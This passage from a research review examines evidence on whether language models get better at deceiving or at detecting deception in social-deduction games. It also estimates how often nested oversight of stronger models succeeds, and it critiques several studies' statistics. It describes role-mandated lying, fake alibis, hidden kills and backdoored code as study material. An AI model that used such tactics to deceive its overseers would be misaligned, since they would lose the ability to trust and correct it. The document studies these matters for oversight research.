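| Mafia | Rises | Rises faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | Flat | Rises | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Rises steeply | Rises slightly | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Mostly flat | Rises | 9.4% |

### Nested oversight

The last column of the table gives an estimate for nested oversight, in which a trusted weak model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of an even stronger one. Each step covers a smaller gap in ability than a single step would, but every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances for each step.

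Suppose the final target is 400 points more capable than the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at both overseeing and deceiving. If overseers and deceivers of equal ability are evenly matched, the first overseer would catch the target directly 1/(1 + 10) = 9% of the time. Splitting the task into two steps of 200 points would lower the chance of success to 6%, because each step would succeed only 24% of the time and both must succeed.

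If overseers have a 400-point advantage over deceivers of equal ability, direct oversight succeeds 50% of the time. With two nested steps, each step succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time. With three, the chance that all succeed falls to 56%. In this example, nesting helps only because the contest already favors the overseer.

For Mafia, Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight across a 400-point gap would succeed 13.5% of the time with the best number of steps. This is compatible with detection improving faster than deception, because the slopes measure how much each skill gains from extra ability, and an overseer that starts 400 points behind may still lose most of its games.

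The precise figure for a 400-point gap deserves little weight. The 14 models ranged from 1103 to 1377 on Chatbot Arena, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The estimate is also lower than the villagers' win rate would be if they ignored the discussion and voted out a random player each day. They would then win 37.5% of games that start with a vote and 46.7% of games that start with a night killing. Either a much stronger mafioso would talk the villagers into voting worse than chance, or the straight lines don't hold at a 400-point gap. These win rates also contradict the statement by Engels and colleagues that random players almost never win any of these games except Debate.

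### Why the two studies disagree

The most obvious difference is the make-up of the teams. In the Among Us tournament, a good detector was usually teamed with four other models and could improve only one vote in five, whereas a better model in the Mafia study improved all five villagers.

This difference can give a model unequal ratings for equal skills. Suppose a team's strength is the average of its members' strengths, and one model is 200 Elo points better than the other models in both roles. As an impostor with an average partner, it raises its team's strength by 100 points, which is enough to win 64% of otherwise even games. As one of five crewmates, it raises the crew's strength by only 40 points, enough to win 56%. After many games, its Deception Elo would settle about 100 points above average and its Detection Elo only about 40 points above.

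Golechha and Garriga-Alonso note that most reasoning models fall on the deception side of the line where the two ratings rise equally. On the assumptions above, any model better than average at everything would fall on that side. A 40-point lead would also be hard to detect, because with about 570 seats per model, the margin of error on a crewmate's win rate is about 4 percentage points, or nearly 30 points of Elo.

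Mixed teams can't be the whole explanation, though. In 400 separate games between just two models, the larger one, Llama 3.3 70B, did better as an impostor, while the much smaller Phi-4 did better as a crewmate. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso take this as further evidence that greater capability helps deception more than detection, but a comparison of two models can't establish a trend.

Task wins are another possible cause, since they raise a crew's rating without any lie detection. Villagers in the Mafia study have no tasks and can win only by voting for the right player, though they may do so by luck. Their results should therefore reflect detection skill more clearly than a crew's do.

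The studies also differ in the number of liars, and two impostors can support each other in ways that a lone mafioso can't.

The choice of models matters too, because none of the 14 models in the Mafia study was a reasoning model, while the Among Us result mostly concerns the difference between reasoning models and other models. Both findings could be true if detection improves faster than lying as ordinary chat models become more capable, but training for reasoning improves lying more than detection.

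The Chatbot Arena scale is a less likely explanation. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the scores partly reflect what people like in an answer, but they plotted both skills against the same scores. Stretching or squeezing the scale would therefore change both slopes by the same factor, and the steeper one would stay steeper. Release date, which Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used for their trend, is a cruder measure because companies keep releasing small, cheap models alongside their best ones.

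### Asking the players what they believe

*Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems* (Mirakhor, 2026), a later master's thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, partly tests these explanations. It introduces AmongUs-X, a version of Among Us that measures players' beliefs as well as who wins. The thesis covers 8,718 games with 21 models from seven families, although it sometimes refers to 21 families. In 1,920 games, each model played against copies of itself. In the other 6,798, one model played all the crewmates and another played the impostors.

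At every meeting, each player states the probability that each of the others is an impostor, once before anyone speaks and again just before the vote. Mirakhor's detection score is 1 minus the average squared error of these probabilities. Suppose a crewmate gives the real impostor 70% and three innocent players 20%, 10% and 0%. The squared errors are 0.09, 0.04, 0.01 and 0, which average 0.035, so the score is 0.965.

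A crewmate with no evidence can score 0.81 by giving each of the four other players a 25% probability. The table compares average scores from games between copies of the same model with the score a crewmate would get by stating the base rate at the start of the game.

| Crewmates and impostors | Crew win rate | Detection score | Score for stating the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and 1 | 93.5% | 0.871 | 0.813 |
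| 5 and 1 | 92.3% | 0.883 | 0.840 |
| 4 and 2 | 45.6% | 0.749 | 0.760 |
| 5 and 2 | 65.2% | 0.776 | 0.778 |

When there was one impostor, the crewmates clearly knew something about who it was, but with two they did no better on average than players who had learned nothing. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso used five crewmates and two impostors, while Engels and colleagues used a single liar, so the number of liars may explain much of their disagreement. Models still differed with two impostors, and those that were better at detection also tended to win more as the crew.

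Mirakhor's conclusion that "detection is solved but deception is not" overstates how well the models detect deception. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.857 over the four set-ups, where stating the base rate would score about 0.80. The smallest open model, Llama 3.2 3B, averaged 0.761, which is below that baseline.

AmongUs-X nonetheless supports Engels and colleagues on the direction of the trend, although earlier results from the same game had suggested the opposite. Among open models, the detection score rose from 0.797 for models with 3 to 4 billion parameters to 0.831 for models with 26 to 70 billion. Mirakhor's measure of deception did not improve with size.

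The study also tests three models with and without extended reasoning. The detection score rose with reasoning for all three: from 0.818 to 0.851 for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 0.845 to 0.856 for GPT-5.4 Mini, and from 0.809 to 0.822 for GPT-5.4 Nano. This counts against the idea that reasoning helps only liars. The deception measure got worse for all three, but each model played against itself, so its impostors also faced better detectors.

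The software complicates these comparisons by helping both sides. It gives impostors a false alibi after each kill and a choice of three ready-made lies before each meeting. It also checks players' claims about where they were against the game's records, and can mark a false one as a lie in the listeners' prompts. Mirakhor added these aids so that forgetfulness and accidental confessions wouldn't decide games. But a larger model may score higher partly because it uses the lie flags better, and an ordinary crewmate doesn't have those flags.

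### Whether winning tracks belief

Mirakhor measures deception by how far an impostor lowers the crewmates' suspicion of it during a meeting. If three crewmates put their suspicion of an impostor at 50%, 40% and 30% before the meeting and at 40%, 60% and 50% afterwards, the average has risen from 40% to 50% and the impostor scores −0.10. All 21 models had negative average scores when they played against themselves, from −0.005 to −0.167, which means that suspicion of the impostor rose on average during meetings.

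Mirakhor infers that impostors win by killing efficiently and surviving, without deceiving anyone, but this doesn't follow. Crewmates share evidence at meetings, so suspicion of a guilty player would probably rise even if the player said nothing. An impostor whose lies limit the rise to 10 points, when it would otherwise have been 30, has deceived the crew but still gets a negative score. To measure the effect of the lies, Mirakhor would need to compare these meetings with similar ones in which the impostor stayed silent.

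The thesis then compares ratings based on wins with the belief measures. Across the 20 models that played against other models, a crew rating based on the log-odds of winning had a correlation of 0.81 with the detection score and 0.83 with how far the crewmates agreed on a target. The impostor rating had a correlation of only 0.22 with the deception measure and 0.47 with a measure that combines survival and kills. The link with kills isn't surprising, because impostors can win by killing crewmates.

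So win-based ratings tracked the crewmates' beliefs fairly well, but there is little sign that they tracked how impostors changed those beliefs. The correlation between crew rating and detection also falls to 0.44 and 0.48 under two standard rating methods that account for opponents' strength. With only 20 models, a correlation of 0.44 is barely distinguishable from zero.

The abstract's claim that these ratings "miss impostor deception entirely" is also too strong. A correlation of 0.22 among 20 models is compatible with a true value from about −0.25 to 0.60. When models played against themselves, the correlation between impostor win rate and the deception measure was 0.65, although the thesis describes the relationship as essentially flat. Weak detection could produce this correlation even if the models had no skill at lying, since a poor crew both suspects its impostors less and loses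 to them more.

These results also depend on whether the stated beliefs are meaningful. Mirakhor checked whether, for example, players given a 70% chance of being impostors were impostors 70% of the time. The average discrepancy was about 11 percentage points when models played against themselves, and less than 1 point when they played against other models. The second figure is hard to trust because the published data behind it imply that only 2% to 6% of the players being judged were impostors. In every set-up, at least a fifth of a crewmate's fellow players are impostors at the start.

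AmongUs-X makes the original Among Us result harder to interpret. An impostor can raise its Deception Elo by choosing good moments to kill or avoiding witnesses. Reasoning models may just plan these moves better, as stronger models in Backdoor Code wrote more working backdoors but hid them no better. So the claim that deception is improving faster than detection depends on a rating that may not measure deception and that understates improvements in detection. The evidence that detection improves at least as fast is somewhat better, but most of it comes from games with a single liar or from a version of Among Us that helps the listeners.

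### A very large test with secret words

Running more games doesn't by itself solve these problems. In *Who's the Impostor?*, Fu ran 90,720 four-player games with nine models. Three players get the same secret word and the impostor gets a related one. The players describe their words, then vote on who the impostor is.

Impostor win rates varied from 27.8% to 69.0%. Models that were better at identifying the impostor also tended to do better in the games (a correlation of about 0.61), but a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in six. It compares only a handful of models, even though tens of thousands of games make each model's score precise. A player's influence correlated more strongly (about 0.87) with its position in the network of votes, which suggests that results depended heavily on who voted with whom.

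Speaking in the middle or at the end reduced the impostor's chances by about 1 percentage point. But in Mini-Mafia, the liar did better when speaking last, so the direction of this effect depends on the game.

### Rankings of current models

Published rankings go out of date quickly. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals* describes a 2025 Werewolf tournament in which seven models played ten matches against each of the others. The Decoder reported that GPT-5 came first after 210 games, each with two werewolves among six players. Foaster rated the models separately in each role, which is more informative than a single ranking. But each model played only 60 games, so the margin of error on its overall win rate is about 13 percentage points, and larger for its win rate in each role.

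Google's Werewolf leaderboard is more recent but also predates the strongest current models. Kelly published a version dated January 22, 2026, and according to The Decoder's *Gemini models dominate new AI rankings for strategic board games*, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash held the top places. Kelly describes models noticing when a player's votes didn't fit their public claims and using this to persuade teammates. But the leaderboard gives each model one rating, so a high place could reflect good lying, good detection or both.

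*Game Arena* (2026), a September paper about the same platform, explains that models write private reasoning alongside each action. Researchers could compare this reasoning with what the player said to separate skill at lying from skill at detecting lies. *MindGames* (2026), which grew out of a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 conference, tests models on several games, including ones with hidden information, which makes a ranking less likely to reflect the quirks of one set of rules.

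The newest evidence comes from Blood on the Clocktower, a more complicated relative of Werewolf. *The benchmark where AIs have to lie to win* (Patel, November 2026) describes many matches between different models. Every player has a role with a special power. The evil players know one another, and their leader, the Demon, kills someone each night. The good players win by executing the Demon. The good players' powers give them information about the game, so the evil players must invent stories that fit the information already revealed and find ways to corrupt what comes out later.

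Patel saw progress on both sides. Evil players carried out secret schemes together and bluffed on the spot, while good players pooled their information to expose these schemes. The models were weaker at planning and reasoning over a long game.

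## Judging single statements during play

Some researchers score judges on each statement, because a win or a rating can't show which lies the players noticed. This also gives them far more data per game, since a game of Werewolf may contain 30 statements but has only one result. The scores can show which kinds of deception get past the judges.

To score a judge, researchers need to know which statements were deceptive. The software records every player's role but not what a player meant by a remark. Some studies ask the speaker. Others rely on an outside person or AI model with access to the roles, or apply a fixed rule. Researchers usually can't use the other players' opinions, because those are the judgments being tested.

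### Labels based on roles or game records

Kao and colleagues use the simplest rule, which is to count everything a mafia player says as a lie. This takes no extra work, but it labels the speaker rather than the statement. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, point out that a wolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. They studied 5,404 public statements from 150 games of Chinese-language Werewolf played by 12 models, and describe their results as differences in how the roles talk, not as evidence of lying.

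Those differences are real. Five AI judges each read 480 single statements, half from ordinary wolves and half from ordinary villagers, after seeing two labeled examples from each side. Their accuracy in identifying the speaker's side ranged from 60.8% to 70.2%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

But a judge can do this without noticing any deception. Cui and colleagues also trained a simple text classifier, which distinguished the wolf side from ordinary villagers with 88.1% accuracy. The same kind of classifier distinguished the Seer and the other special good roles from ordinary villagers with 89.8% accuracy, although they are all on the same side. It had presumably learned what each role tends to talk about.

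Single words can mislead in the same way. Wolves scored higher than villagers on emotional language, but nearly all of the difference came from the word *tai* ("too"), as in a wolf's remark that two matching reports were "too much of a coincidence". Wolves also used more words of both certainty and uncertainty. Yui and He (2026) analyzed 882,510 Werewolf messages labeled by role in a blog post, *When AI Deceives, It Looks Nothing Like Human Deception*. They found that models used fewer words of certainty as werewolves, so this sign of deception may not hold across different sets of games.

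A stricter rule is to check what players say against the game's log. *QUACK* (Yuan, Song and colleagues, 2026) does this in a game modeled on Among Us, with five crewmates and one impostor. GPT-5.5 breaks each remark into separate claims, such as where a player was or whom they saw, and a program compares each claim with the log. A person checked 200 of these claims and found that the system had extracted and judged 199 correctly.

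Over 270 games with three models, 22.1% of the impostors' checkable claims were false. The crewmates, who had no reason to lie, got 15.1% of their claims about locations and sightings wrong. A false claim is therefore weak evidence of guilt. If all six players made 100 checkable claims each, and the crewmates' error rate applied to every kind of claim, the five crewmates would make about 76 false claims and the impostor about 22. A false claim would come from the impostor 23% of the time, only slightly more than the 17% for a claim picked at random.

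Yuan and colleagues also report that crews voted out the impostor after 75.2% of the meetings in which it told a checkable lie. The crewmates didn't necessarily recognize the lie. They couldn't consult the log, and they may have had other evidence, such as having seen the murder.

A game log shows whether a claim is false but not whether the speaker knew it was false. FIBS, a dataset Hollinsworth and colleagues built partly from Among Us games, labels transcripts by whether they contain a statement the speaker knew was false, so honest mistakes don't count.

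### Asking the speaker

In WOLF, the eight-player Werewolf study by Agarwal and colleagues, the speaker decides whether each of its remarks and vote explanations is deceptive and labels it privately. It also records how confident it is in the label and explains why it chose it, so that deliberate deception can be separated from mistakes. The other players give their own ratings, along with a suspicion score from 0 (full trust) to 1 (certainty of deception).

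The software then updates each player's running suspicion of the speaker:

new suspicion = 0.7 × latest score + 0.3 × old suspicion

If a player's suspicion is 0.5 and the next remark scores 0.9, suspicion rises to 0.78. If the remark after that scores 0.2, suspicion falls to 0.37. Agarwal and colleagues intend trust to settle only after repeated patterns, but because each new remark has a weight of 0.7, the last two remarks account for 91% of the suspicion score.

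One paper reports that players detected deception with 71–73% precision and 52% overall accuracy. During the game, suspicion of Werewolves rose from about 52% to over 60%, while suspicion of Villagers and the Doctor stayed near 45%. These results would suggest models are poor at spotting individual lies but gradually work out who the liars are. However, different parts of the paper give incompatible figures for how much deception there was.

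| Part of the paper | Amount of data | Share labeled deceptive by the speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 7,320 statements | 31% of Werewolves' turns |
| Summary of results | 324 statements | 69.4% |
| Breakdown by role | 324 statements | 72.5% overall, 75.7% for Werewolves |
| Judgments by other players | 1,711 judgments | 71.8% |
| Breakdown by type of deception | 710 statements | 40.0% |

The workshop abstract by Agarwal and colleagues gives another total, 7,230 statements. None of these totals matches the reported average of 32.4 statements per game, which would give 3,240 statements over 100 games. Ten games would produce 324, so several of the results may be based on a tenth of the games.

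The detection figures are also inconsistent. By the published counts, players flagged 702 of 1,228 deceptive cases and 213 of 483 honest ones, which gives 77% precision, 57% recall and 57% accuracy. The paper's overall row lists 72%, 48% and 52%. Its recall and accuracy are lower than those for every individual role, which is impossible if the row combines the roles.

Neither version shows much skill, since flagging everything would have given 72% precision and 72% accuracy. The suspicion scores had an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.58, just above guessing. Their average squared error was 0.26 to 0.29, worse than the 0.25 a player would get by answering 0.5 every time.

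### What the speakers' labels do to the score

The labels are a bigger problem than the arithmetic. Villagers marked 107 of their 150 statements as deceptive (71%), and Werewolves marked 56 of 74 (76%), so the labels barely distinguish the side that has to lie from the side that doesn't. Agarwal and colleagues explain that Villagers often admitted to hedging or leaving something out. Such a label can be accurate for the Seer, because a Seer who hides its role to stay alive is deceiving the others. Ordinary Villagers have no secret role to protect, so many of their labels probably describe caution.

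A judge that knew exactly who the Werewolves were could still score poorly on these labels. If it flagged all 74 of their statements as deceptive and nothing else, it would be right about the 56 Werewolf statements labeled deceptive and the 71 statements by other players labeled honest. That is 127 out of 324 statements, or 39% accuracy. A judge that flagged every statement would score 73%.

In Agarwal and colleagues' results, the other players flagged 57.5% of omissions and only 40.1% of fabrications, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that omissions tend to go unnoticed while fabrications get caught. The players also flagged 51.4% of the statements labeled honest, more than the 48% average across all types of deception.

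At the end of the game, Villagers were less suspicious of Werewolves (46.0%) than of the Seer (53.7%) or the Doctor (51.7%). This casts doubt on the finding that suspicion of Werewolves grew, which would otherwise be the most encouraging one. The Doctor's average suspicion is 60.8% in the breakdown by role but about 45% in the analysis of trends.

WOLF's design is still useful because it records what the speaker intended and what each listener thought at the same moment. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the labels are subjective and that asking for them may change how the models behave. They have released the logs, so other researchers could relabel the statements. Until someone does, the 52% figure is weak evidence of how well models detect lies. The Werewolves won 70 of the 100 games, the Villagers won 10, and the rest had no winner. These results are consistent with weak detection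 but could have other causes.

### Vague talk in Among Us

An outside labeler avoids relying on the speaker's account of itself. In *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, Milkowski and Weninger had copies of Llama 3.2, a Meta model, play 1,100 games of Among Us. They tried 11 combinations of crewmates and impostors, with 100 games of each. Gemini, Google's model, then labeled what the players said at meetings, using three categories of deception from research on human communication:

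- Falsification means stating something known to be false, such as an impostor's claim to have been in another room during a murder.
- Concealment means leaving out relevant facts.
- Equivocation means misleading people with vague or noncommittal language, such as "I was near Storage earlier, but I didn't really see what happened."

Equivocation made up 91.2% of the deceptive statements, falsification 2.2% and concealment 0.7%. The rest were missing or unreadable. Taken at face value, these figures mean that a judge that caught every false statement would still find only about one deceptive statement in 45. To find more, it would have to judge vagueness, but honest players are often vague too because they didn't see anything.

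However, the labels may overstate how often players equivocate. The published coding scheme has three kinds of deception and a category for missing text, but none for honest statements. An innocent "let's all check Electrical next" fits none of these categories, and a labeler that has to choose one might call it equivocation. Milkowski and Weninger also classified the same dialogue by its purpose and found that 98% of statements were suggestions or instructions like this one.

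The reliability checks can't rule out that the coding scheme lacks a category, because people and models can apply an incomplete scheme consistently. In a sample of 50 statements, Gemini agreed with the human coders 86% of the time, while the two coders agreed with each other 73% of the time. When Gemini labeled the whole dataset three times, 87.2% of the statements got the same label each time.

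Milkowski and Weninger find that impostors equivocate more under social pressure, based on a correlation of 0.56 between ejections and equivocation across games. The correlation could partly reflect game length. An ejection can happen only after a meeting, and everyone speaks at meetings, so games with more ejections will tend to have more statements of every kind. Separating the effect of pressure from the amount of talk would require comparing the share of equivocal statements before and after someone accuses the speaker.

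Equivocation did little to help the impostors win. The mix of deception types was similar in games won and lost, and none of the three types predicted who would win. Milkowski and Weninger see vagueness as a defensive habit, possibly a result of training that penalizes outright falsehoods, but they did not test that explanation. Yui and He found a similar pattern among eight newer models. Those that hedged more as werewolves tended to win less, but eight models are too few to establish the pattern.

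### Earlier messages in Avalon

A single remark contains little evidence, but the rest of the conversation might help because a judge who has read the whole game can notice when a player contradicts an earlier statement. Clay, Jimenez-Ruiz and Madhyastha (2026), in *Looking Into The Past*, tested this by asking Gemini 2.0 Flash whether individual Avalon messages were true or deceptive, with and without all the earlier messages from the same game.

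Human players wrote the messages, which Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) had collected from 20 six-player games and labeled by hand for *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*. Of the 2,384 messages, about 82% counted as true and 18% as deceptive.

With the game history, Gemini's accuracy rose from 37.8% to 69.5%, which Clay and colleagues present as an improvement of up to 31%. Answering "true" every time would have scored 82%. Balanced accuracy is a fairer measure. It averages the judge's accuracy on true messages and its accuracy on deceptive ones, so guessing scores 50% on this measure however rare deception is. Gemini's balanced accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 52.5%.

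Those two measures are enough to work out what changed. If t is the share of true messages that Gemini got right and d the share of deceptive ones, then without the history

0.82t + 0.18d = 0.378 and (t + d)/2 = 0.520

which gives t = 0.30 and d = 0.74. The same calculation for the games with history gives t = 0.79 and d = 0.26.

| | True messages judged correctly | Deceptive messages judged correctly | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
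|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message alone | 30% | 74% | 37.8% | 52.0% |
| With earlier messages | 79% | 26% | 69.5% | 52.5% |
| Always answering "true" | 100% | 0% | 82.0% | 50.0% |

The history hardly improved Gemini's ability to tell true messages from deceptive ones. Gemini went from calling most messages deceptive to calling most of them true, which raised its accuracy because most of them were true. With the history, it missed about three quarters of the deceptive messages.

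Clay and colleagues ran into the same problem with older kinds of text classifier. One of them, ModernBERT, labeled every message true and had an accuracy of 82%. When they put the messages in the same prompt format that Gemini received, ModernBERT labeled every message deceptive and its accuracy was 18%. Its balanced accuracy was 50% both times.

They also tried five versions of Gemini's prompt on a sample of 480 messages, half true and half deceptive. The best versions reached 54.8% accuracy, which is only just distinguishable from guessing. Choosing the best of five results also makes a score this high more likely to occur by chance.

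The labels limit how well any judge could score. Stepputtis and colleagues gave deception labels only to evil players, so when Merlin pretends not to know who is evil, the message counts as true. Clay and colleagues chose Avalon partly because both sides have reason to lie, and some of their prompts warn Gemini that Merlin may do so. A judge that followed this warning and caught Merlin lying would lose points. Clay and colleagues also say they struggled to label the messages accurately themselves.

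Context may still be useful. Gemini 2.0 Flash is an old model, and Clay and colleagues suggest telling the judge to compare a message with the same player's earlier behavior, which their prompts did not do. Context may also help more with judging players than with judging messages. In the earlier study by Stepputtis and colleagues, GPT-4 identified evil players better with the full record of the game than when it saw one round at a time with a summary of its earlier guesses.

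### Deception without words

The discussion so far has covered players' statements but not their actions. *Lies We Can See* (Ahn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduces MineAmongUs, a version of Among Us built inside the video game Minecraft. Two impostors and six crewmates, all controlled by models that can process images, play on a three-dimensional map.

Models playing as impostors made no kills in ten games when they had only a first-person view, so Ahn and colleagues gave every player in the main experiments a written map that tracked where the others had last been.

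Two of the researchers reviewed the logs of 48 games and listed 23 deceptive acts. Eleven are physical, such as pretending to do a task, killing only when nobody is watching, or walking away from a body without reporting it. The other 12 are verbal, such as inventing an alibi or accusing someone else. An AI judge, Qwen3.6-27B, then labeled the remaining games. Its agreement with the human labels was about 0.7 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with about 0.8 between the two humans. Unlike the crewmates, the judge had access to private notes in which impostors gave the purpose of many of their actions.

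In the first experiment, Ahn and colleagues ran 192 games with two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3.6-27B, and varied the impostors' memory, planning, prompts and opportunity to reflect after meetings. The judge found 11,183 deceptive acts, 60% of them physical, so someone who read only the meeting transcripts would have missed most of the deception.

The verbal acts were almost the reverse of what Milkowski and Weninger found.

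| | Among Us (Milkowski and Weninger) | MineAmongUs (Ahn and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 2.2% | 91.8% |
| Equivocation | 91.2% | 1.4% |
| Concealment | 0.7% | 6.8% |
| Missing or unreadable | 6.0% | – |

The models may differ in how they lie, but the definitions could account for much of the gap. MineAmongUs classes it as falsification when an impostor answers suspicion by accusing someone else, and such accusations make up 39% of the falsifications. In the other study, "let's vote for Blue" could easily count as equivocation. Half of the impostor set-ups in MineAmongUs also included a prompt with worked examples of deceptive tactics. The share of deception that a fact-checker could catch therefore depends heavily on the game, the prompt and the labeling scheme, and neither 2% nor 92% is a safe estimate for models in general.

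Ahn and colleagues conclude that physical deception matters more for winning than verbal deception. Killing out of sight had the strongest correlation with impostor wins (0.43), followed by fleeing after a kill (0.41). Accusing someone else had a correlation of 0.16, and inventing an alibi had none. But killing out of sight and fleeing after a kill both involve a kill, which itself helps an impostor win, so they would correlate with winning even if secrecy made no difference. A better test would compare secret kills with kills in front of witnesses.

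Pretending to do tasks is a purer case of deception because its only use to the impostor is to influence what others believe. In the first experiment, it was almost uncorrelated with winning (−0.07). In the second, 12 models played one another in 1,152 games, and the judge labeled 576 games by the three most successful and the three least successful impostors. The successful models faked tasks 12.6 times per game, compared with 1.9 times for the unsuccessful ones. Across these six models, faking tasks had a correlation of 0.72 with winning, but a correlation that strong would arise by chance about one time in ten. Choosing only the best and worst models also makes a strong correlation more likely.

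The top models also used different kinds of deception. Gemini 3 Flash, which won 70.8% of its games as the impostor, pretended to be an ordinary crewmate in 40% of its deceptive acts. Kimi K2.5, which won 66.7%, relied more on false statements, which made up 43% of its deceptive acts. A judge tuned to detect one kind could miss the other.

Crews in MineAmongUs rarely needed to identify the impostors to win. In the first experiment, they won 105 games, 98 by finishing their tasks and seven by voting out both impostors. When GPT-4.1 mini played both sides, the crew won 55 games, none by voting.

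## Agents built or trained to find the hidden enemy

Most of the judges described so far were general-purpose models that received the rules, a role and some instructions. With more help, they might detect deception much better. Working mostly with Avalon and Among Us, researchers have given models a set routine for thinking before they speak, paired them with a program that calculates the probabilities, and trained them on the games. Each approach has produced agents that win more often or identify more enemies. But hidden enemies also reveal themselves through their actions, so better results don't necessarily mean that the agents recognize lies better.

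### The first Avalon agents

Stepputtis and colleagues used their 20 human Avalon games to test whether a model reading the record could work out each player's role. They kept six games for testing and measured success with the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For identifying evil players, random guessing had an F1 score of 0.34, GPT-4 scored 0.58 with the full record of chat and play, and people who read the same games scored 0.72. For comparison, a judge that flags four players, including both evil ones, scores 0.67 (50% precision and 100% recall). The prompt told the models to give only a list of roles, so they couldn't reason in writing first. Training GPT-3.5 on 14 other games did not help it find evil players in the six test games (it scored 0.47 before and 0.41 after), but 14 games are very little to learn from, and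 the test games contain only 12 evil players.

Light and colleagues conclude from their Avalon games that GPT-3.5 could often tell who was evil but couldn't use this to vote and choose teams sensibly. When it could join in the discussion, its deduction accuracy was 76.0%, slightly better than the 71.8% of the simple bot that ignores the discussion. Yet the good side won less often with GPT-3.5 than with the bot.

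*Avalon's Game of Thoughts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes recursive contemplation, or ReCon, a routine meant to improve both how an agent thinks and how it speaks. In the first stage, the only one about reading other players, the agent guesses their roles from the game so far, thinks in private and drafts a statement. In the second, it imagines how good and evil players would each react to the draft, then revises its thoughts and its statement. This helps it avoid giving away secrets such as Merlin's identity.

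Against evil players with an ordinary step-by-step prompt, ReCon raised the good side's success rate from 15.0% to 83.3%. When the evil side used ReCon too, the good side succeeded only 19.4% of the time, so nearly all of the gain depended on having a weaker opponent. Wang and colleagues still count this result in ReCon's favor, because the evil side's success rate fell from 85.0% to 70.6%. But 19.4% and 70.6% add up to only 90%, so the two rates may not come from the same games.

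It is also unclear how much of ReCon's success came from detection. The evil side can win by identifying Merlin, so a good side that hides Merlin better will win more often even if it is no better at finding enemies. The game logs do contain individual cases of detection. In one, an Assassin argued that swapping a good player for an evil one would make the team more balanced. The model with the ordinary prompt accepted the argument, while the model with ReCon noticed its flaw.

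### What a failed quest reveals

Players can learn a lot in Avalon without listening to anyone. Suppose two of six players are evil. There are 15 possible evil pairs, and each player belongs to five of them, so everyone starts with a one in three chance of being evil.

A and B go on the first quest, and it fails. At least one of them must be evil, which rules out the six pairs made up only of C, D, E and F. Nine pairs remain. One is A and B together, and the other eight combine A or B with one of the four players who stayed behind. A belongs to five of the nine pairs and C to two, so

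P(A is evil) = 5/9 = 56%

P(C is evil) = 2/9 = 22%

If A, C and D then go on a second quest and it also fails, only seven pairs fit both results, and A is in five of them.

| Chance of being evil | A | B | C or D | E or F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any quest | 33% | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After A and B fail | 56% | 56% | 22% | 22% |
| After A, C and D also fail | 71% | 43% | 29% | 14% |

The calculation treats all the remaining pairs as equally likely, although a quest is more likely to fail with two evil players on it than with one. Accounting for this changes the results very little. If each evil player sabotages a quest 70% of the time, the chances after the first failure become 57% and 22%.

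These chances apply to an outside judge. A player on the quest can do much better. If A is good, A knows after the first failure that B is evil, whatever B says. But A will have difficulty convincing the others, because an evil A would accuse B too.

Language models are not always good at this kind of elimination. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (Rahimirad, Gergerli and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with five players, two of them evil. Alice and Bob fail one quest, and Carol and Dave fail the next. Each failed quest must have included an evil player, and there are only two, so Eve must be good. Two smaller versions of DeepSeek-R1, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, missed this. The paper quotes a wrong answer that gives all five players, including Eve, a 50% chance of being evil.

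### GRAIL: a language model with a probability calculator

The same researchers built GRAIL, an agent that leaves such calculations to a separate program. Rahimirad and colleagues published it in 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language technology. GRAIL plays only on the good side, in a six-player version of Avalon with two evil players and no Merlin. In each round it works as follows:

1. A factor graph, which is a network connecting unknown quantities to the evidence and rules that constrain them, keeps track of how likely each player is to be evil. One part enforces the rule that exactly two players are evil. Other parts estimate each player's chance of being evil from the quest teams, the votes on those teams and the results. A small neural network makes these estimates. It learned to do so from more than 100,000 human games without their chat.
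2. A language model reads the chat and says whether suspicion of each player should go up, go down or stay the same. The software turns this into a prior probability of 0.5 + β, 0.5 − β or 0.5, where β sets how much weight the talk gets. It is close to zero in early rounds and grows later.
3. The graph combines the estimates, the priors and the two-evil rule. Its parts repeatedly pass one another numbers that represent which roles fit best, until the beliefs stop changing or the program reaches its limit of 20 passes. This is called belief propagation.
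4. A fixed rule turns the beliefs into actions. As leader, GRAIL proposes the players it thinks are most likely to be good. It votes for a team only if it considers every member more likely good than evil, except in the first round, when it approves any team.

The language model also writes GRAIL's messages to the other players, using the beliefs from the graph.

β determines how much weight the talk gets relative to a quest result. With β at 0.1, a judgment that suspicion should go up gives a prior of 0.6, which multiplies the odds that a player is evil by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. In the example above, C's odds after the first failed quest are 2:7. The judgment would raise them to 3:7, or from 22% to 30%. The failed quest raised A's odds from 1:2 to 5:4, a factor of 2.5. GRAIL's approximate method won't reproduce these numbers exactly, but it combines the evidence in the same way.

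Rahimirad and colleagues tested teams of four identical good agents against teams of two identical evil ones, in 20 games per pairing. GRAIL and ReCon both used GPT-4.1, while DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini are reasoning models that played without a special method. The table shows how often the good side won.

| Good side | Random evil side | ReCon | DeepSeek-R1 | o4-mini | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
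| GRAIL | 95% | 45% | 70% | 90% | 75% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90% | 35% | 70% | 90% | 71% |
| ReCon | 80% | 15% | 50% | 25% | 43% |
| o4-mini | 70% | 5% | 25% | 50% | 38% |

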